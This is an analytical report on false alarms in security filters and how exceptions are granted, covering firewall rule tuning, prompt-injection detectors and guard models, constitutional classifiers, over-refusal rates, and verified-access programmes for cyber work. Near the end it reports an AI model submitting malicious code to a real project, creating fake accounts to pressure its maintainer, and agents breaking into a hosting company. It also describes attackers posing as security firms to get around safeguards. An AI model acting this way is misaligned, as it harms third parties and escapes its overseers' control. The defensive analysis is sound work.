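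### An attack the project decided not to detect

Avoiding false alarms sometimes means letting suspicious requests through. Michela Toscano's *False Negatives, False Positives* (April 2025) describes how the CRS team weighs false alarms against missed attacks. A user had reported that the rules let through thousands of requests with SQL commands in one of their headers. Toscano, who was new to the project, wrote two trial rules that caught every request she tested.

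Folini then replayed 508 requests from the user's log. He extended four existing rules to cover the header and ran them at PL 2. Coverage rose to 82%, but the rules also began to flag legitimate requests, so the team decided against the change for now.

The main reason was that the attack probably didn't work. The supposed commands looked like random text, and even a working version would have needed an unusual target, such as a program that processes log files unsafely. The project's volunteers also have limited time, and site operators who feel exposed can add their own rule.

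Toscano says the project normally errs on the side of false positives and would rather have administrators write a reasonable number of exclusions than leave them open to attack. She considers this an important difference from most commercial products. The decision fits that policy because the team saw so little benefit in detecting these requests. However, she doesn't say how many false positives the change caused, so readers can't judge the trade-off.

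### Learning the points from data

The CRS gives 5 points for a match on any critical rule, whether that rule produces false alarms every day or never. Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, tested whether a machine-learning model could choose better values. They took 25,000 harmless samples and 25,000 SQL injection samples, trained their models on 40,000 of these and kept 10,000 for the test. The models' only input was which of 52 SQL injection rules had matched each sample, and from this they learned how much each match should count.

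The researchers then compared how many attacks each system caught when its threshold let it flag 1% of the harmless samples.

| Rules in use | Caught with the normal CRS points | Caught with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| PL 1 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| PL 2 | 75.45% | 99.22–99.41% |
| PL 3 | 68.55% | 99.04–99.45% |
| PL 4 | 68.55% | 99.02–99.45% |

With the normal points, the stricter levels caught fewer attacks. They run more rules, which also match more harmless samples, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and attacks with low scores then get through. The firewall missed 375 of the 5,000 test attacks at PL 1 and about 1,570 at PL 3. This supports the manual's advice against combining a high paranoia level with a high threshold.

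The comparison doesn't show that learned weights are better than careful tuning, because nobody wrote exclusions for the ordinary firewall. On a real site, an operator would have removed many of the false alarms at PL 3 and kept the threshold at 5. A 1% false alarm rate is also far too high for a busy site.

Scano and colleagues took their harmless samples from a mixed collection of traffic from many websites, so their experiment didn't adapt the rules to a particular application, although they present the method as a way to do this. The collection has since grown to 1,040,242 requests from 692 sites, according to open-appsec's *WAF comparison project*. Adapting the model to one company would require that company's traffic, correctly sorted into harmless requests and attacks. Bühler needed the application owners for this kind of sorting.

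Learned weights are also less precise than a good exclusion, because a low weight weakens a rule in every field. One version of the model gave 18 rules a weight of zero, which has the same effect as removing them. The model has no information about which field caused a match, so it can't ignore HTML in a blog post and still treat it as suspicious in a login form.

Some rules may get a negative weight, so a match makes the request look safer. That may be accurate for past traffic, but it is risky in a filter that attackers can study. A related paper, *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), found the normal CRS points significantly vulnerable to attackers who change their requests to avoid detection. It reports that a model trained to resist such changes was 85% more robust than plain ModSecurity. Both papers cover only SQL injection, so they don't show whether learned weights would have helped with "La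 France", which set off a rule against Unix commands.

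## Controlled tests of AI input filters on harmless and specialised text

Researchers test AI input filters much as the CRS project tests its rules on newspaper sentences. They collect text they know is harmless, run it through a filter and count how often the filter flags it. The share flagged can range from 0% to almost 100%, depending on the filter and the text.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

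*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore". In a typical case, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu first looked for words that rank much higher in collections of attacks than in collections of ordinary prompts. A language model and three reviewers with security expertise removed the words that had little to do with injection. The language model then wrote 113 prompts with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three.

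Li and Liu (2024) tested four open detectors on harmless prompts, so every flag was a false positive. Each detector flagged more than 40% of the prompts, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In September, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of eight guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The tests used NotInject, and also PHTest, which is a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each model flagged. A range covers several sizes of the same model.

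| Guard model | NotInject, one trigger word | Two | Three | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% | 27–72% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% | 20–32% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% | 7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–10% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

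Granite's rise from 1.77% to 10.62% is an increase from 2 prompts to 12. Only a few prompts separate most of the other models, so their order means little. But six of the eight models flagged more prompts with three trigger words than with one, although the extra words made the prompts no more dangerous. This matters for domain exceptions because a doctor's or security analyst's question often contains several trigger words.

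Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard to avoid this problem. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", so they can learn to rely on a few telltale words. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the prompt and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the prompt is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that lets it restore the words better. It made no errors on NotInject but still flagged 12% of PHTest, so a perfect result on one set of tricky prompts doesn't guarantee the same on another.

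ShieldGemma's results vary even more. It did well on both of these tests, but in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. The tests used different prompts and may have used different settings. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced models in that comparison, still flagged 9.11% of the harmless prompts.

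*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard, Arbiter, blocked 4.80% of prompts on XSTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The paper cites this as evidence that Arbiter isn't prone to blocking harmless prompts, which may be fair compared with other guards. But if the rate carried over to a help desk whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day about killing computer processes, about 48 would still be blocked.

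### Code, manuals and tool outputs

Prompts with trigger words are deliberately difficult. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared three commercial AI platforms in 2025, using mostly everyday requests. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes 1,000 harmless prompts, including code reviews, mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. The team turned on every safety filter at the strictest settings.

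The first platform's input filter blocked one prompt, a code review. The second blocked six, all code reviews. The third blocked 131, of which 95 were mathematics problems, 25 were code reviews, 6 were general knowledge questions and 5 were about images. One of the blocked code reviews was for a harmless but complicated Python script that draws charts.

Unit 42 concludes that code reviews are especially prone to false positives. That fits the results from the first two platforms, but seven prompts is a small sample, and the team doesn't say how many of the 1,000 prompts were code reviews. The third platform's main problem was mathematics. The results also predate March 10, 2025 and apply to the strictest settings, which many customers wouldn't choose. Palo Alto Networks doesn't name the platforms, so customers can't look up the results for their own.

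Technical writing also causes false positives when an application retrieves it from a document collection. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a filter on 500 harmless passages, and the filter alone flagged 8.2% of them. The rate fell to 6.4% when clear markers separated the documents from the application's instructions, and to 5.7% when another check examined the model's answer. Most of the remaining false positives contained language that resembles instructions, such as documentation of system commands.

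The last check reduced false positives because it tested whether the model had obeyed the suspicious text. An operator who can add such a check may not need to exempt the manuals. But Ramakrishnan and Balaji used models that are now very old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and current models may respond differently.

In agents, most of the filter's input is the output of other software. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 injection detectors on such output. Liu replayed the tool calls that solve simulated tasks in two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any planted injections. This produced 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. For comparison, Liu also tested 7,504 passages from emails, web pages and READMEs. The table shows the share of texts that some of the detectors flagged at their default thresholds.

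| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
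| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A task usually needs several tool calls, and Liu counts it as stopped if the detector flags the output of any one call, so PIGuard could flag 29.5% of the outputs but stop 59.8% of the tasks. The flagged outputs included a banking tool's message that it had updated a password.

PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard, which Li and Liu built to avoid false positives on trigger words. InjecGuard beat the other detectors on NotInject in 2024. Its training had made it less sensitive to words such as "ignore", but that didn't help with lists of records and confirmation messages.

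Results on ordinary prose were also a poor guide to false alarms on agent tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it would have stopped most of an agent's tasks. The two agent benchmarks agreed much better with each other about which detectors raise many false alarms, although they have different authors and data formats. Liu therefore advises teams to test a detector on their own agent's tool outputs.

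The table also shows that a filter's results can change greatly between versions. From the first version to the second, Meta's Prompt Guard's rate on AgentDojo fell from 31.9% to 0.6%, while ProtectAI's rose from 3.5% to 30.1%. An operator who wrote exceptions for the first Prompt Guard could probably delete most of them after upgrading, while one who upgraded ProtectAI would need many more.

The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on the kinds of documents and tool responses that agents receive, which probably explains its low false-alarm rates. An operator using ProtectAI v2 might have to exempt most of an agent's tools from filtering. Switching to a detector trained on similar text could remove the same false alarms without leaving any tool unchecked.

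### Legal, medical and non-English text

Differences between filters are just as large on legal text. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests based on written policies for different fields (and unrelated to the PolyGuard-8B model), reports false positive rates on one set of legal examples of 100% for Llama Guard 2, 87.5% for Llama Guard 4, 15% for Amazon Bedrock, and 0% for Azure and ShieldGemma. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so the set probably contained only about 40 harmless examples.

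On another legal set, Bedrock averaged 9.2% but reached 40% in one category. The average would badly mislead a law firm that works mainly in that category. The zeros also need caution, since a filter that ignored legal text entirely would score zero too.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that ShieldGemma struck a substantially better balance than another guard on medical questions. That benchmark concentrates on dangerous questions, but a hospital also needs to know how often a filter blocks routine notes. The study in which Microsoft's filter blocked 3 of 200 emergency department notes gives more relevant evidence, although it was not designed to test the filter. With so few notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

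There is less evidence for languages other than English. NotInject includes some Chinese and Russian prompts, but Lek and colleagues break down their results by the number of trigger words, not by language. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's attacks are all in English. The CRS project's sentence test gave very different results in English and German, which is a good reason to test an AI filter separately in every language its users write in.

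### Filters that follow a written policy

An operator who writes an exception in plain language needs a filter that can apply it. The model in *GLiGuard* (2026) checks text against a supplied list of categories. One of them, "regulated advice", covers unauthorized legal, medical and financial guidance. A hospital pharmacy could, in principle, reword this category or leave it out.

A more permissive category may not correct some of the model's false positives, because they come from how the model interprets text. It occasionally flags harmless questions about family gatherings or romantic interest because it treats the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm. It also flags prompts that begin like a jailbreak, an attempt to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, even if the request is harmless.

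*GLiGuard* also argues that many of its apparent false positives are benchmark errors, where text that a filter should flag is labelled safe, and concludes that the actual false positive rate is lower than the scores suggest. This is plausible, but a team that rechecks only the cases where its model disagrees with the label will mostly find errors whose correction improves the model's score. Operators who label their own test prompts should have a second person check a random sample, including cases where the filter and the label agree.

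Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts its written policy into the training data instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless categories. The list for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes examples for each category, and the classifier learns from them.

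Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. These categories work like domain exceptions written by the developer before training. They can be more precise than switching off a harmful category after training, because the classifier is trained on both harmful and harmless examples. But they apply to every customer, so a pharmacy can't add one for its own staff. Changing them also requires retraining.

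### Refusal rates of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of these classifiers. The first two systems in the table guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the third guards only against chemical weapons. The last four are from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Refusals on real traffic |
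|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Previous generation, as measured in 2026 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The prototype would have been unusable for ordinary customers. To improve it, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and added more varied training examples. They don't report how much each change affected refusals, so readers can't tell how much the expanded list contributed.

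Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. This overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. Much of the earlier improvement, from 0.38% to 0.073%, may come from stricter limits on false positives. Sharma and colleagues accepted up to 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

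The 0.38% is also uncertain, since it represents only about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, with the classifiers in log-only mode. It counts every query the system would have refused, including any that should have been refused, so the false positive rate may be lower.

The final system keeps refusals low partly by checking suspicious text twice. The first check, which is based on the model's internal activity and uses little compute, flags about 5.5% of traffic. A more capable classifier then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. Fewer than one in 100 flagged exchanges end in a refusal. An operator of a simpler filter would have to raise its threshold or write exceptions to get a similar result.

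A low average refusal rate can still hide a much higher rate for one group. In the invented service with a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals. If half of those are among the hospital's 20,000 prompts, the hospital's rate is 1.25%, 25 times the average. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

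Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution to describe the permitted harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%.

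This is the clearest case of a better classifier making an exception unnecessary. Patients can now ask about laboratory results, and clinicians get more help, without Anthropic exempting every question that mentions medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier generally still catches harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends, but it gives no figure for any loss in detection.

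### Measuring what an exception costs

An operator considering an exception needs that missing figure as much as the number of false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) measured the reverse of an exception by adding a detector to an existing filter. False positives on NotInject rose from 3 to 13 of the 339 prompts (0.9% to 3.8%). Switching the detector off for one application would presumably remove the additional false alarms. But the detector earned its perfect score on planted instructions in a test built by people who knew what the detector looks for, so the score is a poor estimate of the protection an operator would give up.

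Liu comes closer by testing how an application's presentation of text affects the detector. AgentDojo's tool outputs consist of labels, such as "message", followed by values. When Liu removed the labels and left only the values, PIGuard's false positives on 585 harmless outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, a drop of 78 false alarms, while the share of attacks it caught stayed at about 73 or 74%. The result applies to tools whose own software writes the labels. If outsiders can influence the labels, someone needs to check them too.

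Another detector, Sheltron, lets the application declare where a text comes from. On AgentDojo, Sheltron wrongly flagged 28.6% of the harmless outputs when the application declared them as "other", but only 10.6% when it declared them as tool results. On τ-bench, the same change lowered the false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. The effect on detection was mixed, although Liu calls such changes a free improvement. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, the same rate used in *ModSec-Learn*, Sheltron caught 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks with the specific declaration and 30.3% with the general one, a loss that an operator who counted only false alarms would have missed. On τ-bench, it caught slightly more with the specific declaration, 95.2% instead of 92.3%.

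More context can also increase false positives. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request along with the tool output, its false positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The developers don't document this use, so the detector may never have been trained on such input.

None of these studies adds an exception like those operators configure, such as a relaxed category for one department, and then counts both the false positives it removes and the attacks it lets through. A hospital could run this experiment on its pharmacy assistant without inventing new attacks.

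1. The hospital collects a few thousand real prompts, removes patients' details and asks pharmacists to confirm which prompts are harmless.
2. Its security team takes known attacks from public benchmarks and adds them to copies of the prompts and documents, in each part of the input that an outsider could write.
3. The filter judges everything twice on a test system, once with the exception and once without. The version and all other settings stay the same.
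4. The team counts the harmless prompts that only the unmodified filter flags, and the attacks that only the unmodified filter catches.
5. The team repeats the test with wider and narrower exceptions, such as one for the whole hospital, one for logged-in pharmacists and one for the question field alone.

Testers should write the exceptions using one part of the harmless prompts and test them on the rest. Otherwise an exception that fits a few memorable complaints will look better than it is.

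The team should also report the detection rate for attacks inside the exception's scope separately, because the overall rate can hide a large drop there. In the invented service, exempting the hospital lowers detection within the hospital from 90% to zero but lowers overall detection only from 90% to 88.2%.

A small test can miss a real loss of detection. If the exception lets through none of 300 attacks that the filter used to catch, the true loss could still be about 1%. Tests with fixed attacks also overstate detection, because real attackers adapt to the filter. Liu treats his own detection rates as upper bounds for this reason. An authorized team that knows about the exception could test it further and report privately to the hospital. The hospital would have to repeat the measurements after each model update, since false alarms and lost detection may both change.

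## Exceptions for verified users: the access programmes for security work

Model developers grant the largest documented domain exceptions in AI filtering to security professionals. A penetration tester, hired to break into a company's systems and report the weak points, asks a model for much the same help as a criminal would. As with the pharmacy's dose questions, a filter can't distinguish their requests from the text alone. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check who the user is and relax their safeguards for accounts that pass.

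### Why security teams need an exception

Anthropic's generally available models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work but allow everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, an Anthropic product manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and some legitimate security work would be diverted to another model. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

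From April, Anthropic ran two programmes for verified users. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, the company's most cyber-capable model family. The original Cyber Verification Program (CVP) relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined the two in a revised CVP, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

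Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The count comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and it doesn't show how many they would have found with an ordinary filtered model. Still, it suggests that blocking all security work would leave many vulnerabilities undiscovered.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The revised CVP has three tiers. The table uses the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants.

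| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
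| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The exception covers only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology is treated like any other user.

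A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with one recognized credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

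Within an approved organization, Anthropic advises giving each team the lowest tier that covers its work and giving most employees no access at all. It was less strict with its earlier partners, the Glasswing members. According to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, they move into the Specialized tier without new approval for current models. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 200 companies and governments. Some of them may not need the widest exception. Firewall operators who carry old exclusions into a new version also risk keeping wider exceptions than they need.

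### Where the exception applies

In Claude Console, where programmers manage their access to the models, an administrator has to assign the exception to a named workspace, which has its own members and settings. Anthropic doesn't allow the exception in the default workspace, which presumably stops an organization's ordinary traffic from getting it by accident. Every administrator counts towards the user limit, and if the organization exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the exception until the number of users is back within the limit.

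Enterprise customers assign the exception to a role, but on a Team plan it applies to every user. If three people in a 40-person company on a Team plan need the exception for security work, the company has to relax the filter for all 40 or move to a plan that can limit the exception to those three.

Anthropic also restricts how programs identify themselves. Many use an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. Organizations in the Defense tier must replace their keys at least every seven days, so if a key leaks at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average. From December 15, 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Programs can instead use Workload Identity Federation, which lets them prove their identity through an existing login system and receive temporary credentials. Staff will also need a second login step that a fake website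 can't capture.

Anthropic's instructions for the Red Team tier conflict. The application requirements call for replacing keys weekly, but the set-up instructions for Claude Console require organizations to turn keys off. An organization that plans for the stricter rule will be safe either way.

Red Team organizations must also attest that they carry out background checks, control the devices their testers use and limit outbound network connections. Claude Console can check the key settings itself and keeps a workspace inactive until the settings comply. Anthropic would probably need an audit to confirm the background checks.

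### Records of what members do

Unlike a firewall exclusion, the CVP normally leaves a record of what passes through it. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, which it uses to monitor for misuse.

Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without data retention. In April, organizations without data retention weren't eligible, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form at the time. Anthropic is also preparing an option that will let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

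The CVP normally requires people to review automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support. For now, only organizations with a data retention exemption can use the CVP there. They get relaxed filters with less outside review, so their own logs matter more.

### Work for customers

Approval covers security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in other companies' software for a reward. A firm that wants to use the exception for customers needs separate approval for each service or product.

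When a security firm wants to use the model to serve customers, Anthropic considers how much control those customers would have. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but a constrained product must be defensive and have data retention on. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model, because it wouldn't have verified the people writing the prompts.

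### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, while Red is for advanced work such as penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception.

In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work.

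| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI, Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point because the model itself still refused. Red users get a different model, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. If an operator relaxes an input filter, the model may likewise still refuse the work. The test covers only advanced requests, so it is weak evidence of Blue's value for ordinary defensive tasks. OpenAI also designed the test and doesn't state how many requests it contains.

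The exception is off by default. An administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and default projects aren't eligible. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must then turn it on before making a request. Programs can name the tier they want with each request. According to OpenAI, if a program doesn't name one, older models may use the highest tier available to it, but GPT-6.1 Terra and later models apply the standard safeguards. This is safer because the filter stays on if a developer forgets the setting.

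Blue also doesn't extend automatically to every new model. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Anthropic's tiers include new models as they come out. Customers don't have to reapply, but their existing exception becomes more powerful with each release, much as a firewall exclusion by tag grows with each update.

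In June, OpenAI asked customers to reserve an entire organization or workspace for internal security work. It now lets them enable Daybreak for individual projects and keep it out of those that handle customer traffic. This is more convenient, but it relies on administrators to separate the two kinds of project correctly. Daybreak is for internal use only. Firms that want to offer it to customers have to join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes.

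Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from data retention, and OpenAI handles requests for one separately. A project with no data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialist model, only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. The model accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key wouldn't work from any other address.

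### Google and biology

Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

Biology has a similar conflict between legitimate research and misuse. OpenAI announced a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted life-science customers in the model's August 2025 system card. Anthropic's CVP doesn't lift the biology safeguards, and the company reduced false positives in Fable 5 by retraining the biology classifier for everyone. The retraining helps patients and students who would never apply to an access programme, but it can't help a virologist whose legitimate question is identical to a dangerous one.

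### A verified account instead of a claim

All these cyber programmes base the exception on a verified account, not on what users say about themselves in a prompt. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-sponsored attackers had posed as employees of legitimate security firms to get help from Claude.

Under the CVP, a false claim like this doesn't get an attacker the exception, because the relaxed safeguards require a verified account. That is a much stronger condition than the web address in the Drupal exclusion. The claim might still influence the standard safeguards or the model, since both have to judge the text.

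Verified users can still have requests blocked because of what they write. Anthropic blocks requests that state malicious intent in every tier, so a prompt can restrict a user's access but not expand it. OpenAI may also block an approved user's request if it looks abusive or is too ambiguous. Honest users will sometimes be blocked, but verifying an account doesn't turn off every check, whereas bypassing a firewall's rule set can.

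### Stolen accounts and insiders

Verification establishes who opened the account, but someone else may be using it, and these accounts are attractive to thieves. Shao reports that in OpenAI's tests, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

The user limits reduce this risk. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others.

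| Accounts | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 | 22% |
| 75 | 53% |
| 500 | 99% |

If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft among *n* accounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On these figures, a large company in the Defense tier could expect a theft almost every year, although the thief would get the least powerful version of the exception. Better login security lowers the 1%, and may matter more than the limits. If the chance per account were 0.1%, the chance of at least one theft among 75 accounts would fall to about 7%.

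OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check and to have a paid plan and a physical security key that nobody can copy. If they remove the key or turn off the required account security, they can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. By contrast, few firewall exclusions end when the conditions that justified them no longer hold.

None of these controls stops an insider, such as a dishonest employee of a testing firm, who can pass the identity check, own the right key and work from an approved address. Background checks may exclude some of these people, but the developer or employer has to notice what the rest are doing. Monitoring is therefore especially important for these programmes, and the exemptions from data retention weaken it.

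### Work beyond the approved purpose

A verified account also doesn't show whose system the user is testing. The same request can be legal or criminal depending on whether the system's owner has permitted the test. Anthropic asks in-house Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI prohibits users from testing a system unless they own it or have explicit permission. The published rules don't describe any routine check that each test has been permitted.

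OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits in Codex. The limits are a useful second boundary because they apply to an agent's actions, whatever the prompt claims. However, the customer sets them, so they protect more against mistakes than against a dishonest customer.

Verification also doesn't cover text written by other people. An approved analyst may ask an agent to examine malware, whose author could have planted instructions for the agent. OpenAI recommends running such work in an isolated environment without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet.

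The model may also go beyond its instructions without help from an attacker. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have prevented this. But the incident shows that a legitimate tester isn't enough to keep a test within bounds. In August, OpenAI was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI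 gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that training works reliably, it will address the risk from misalignment, which identity checks cannot do.

### The burden on independent researchers

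O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that selective access favours large companies. Their software depends on open-source projects whose maintainers lack corporate security budgets. These maintainers may have to handle a large number of flaws that other people's AI tools discover, without having the same tools themselves.

The objection is weaker for the defensive tiers, which are open to individuals and have requirements that are modest for most people. Open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier on an ordinary paid plan by submitting an identity document and a description of their work. The target wait is two days. OpenAI's Blue tier also requires a hardware key, and it isn't available in every region.

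The objection is stronger for advanced work. An independent bug hunter may have to build an exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious, but exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, which accepts only organizations. A new firm with one highly skilled tester could also fail the requirements for small firms. These rules use institutional credentials as a proxy for trustworthiness because credentials are easier to check.

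The developers also offer help that doesn't depend on individual access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a $35 million fund for open-source software, and two months later, in October, Anthropic (2026) announced free security scans for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people protecting essential services. All three announcements predate O’Shei's post. Free scans should help maintainers a good deal if someone has time to fix what the scans find, but they don't let an independent researcher choose what to investigate.

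### Who counts as a defender?

Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. The two companies also sell these tools, so a refusal can put a security firm at a disadvantage against an approved competitor.

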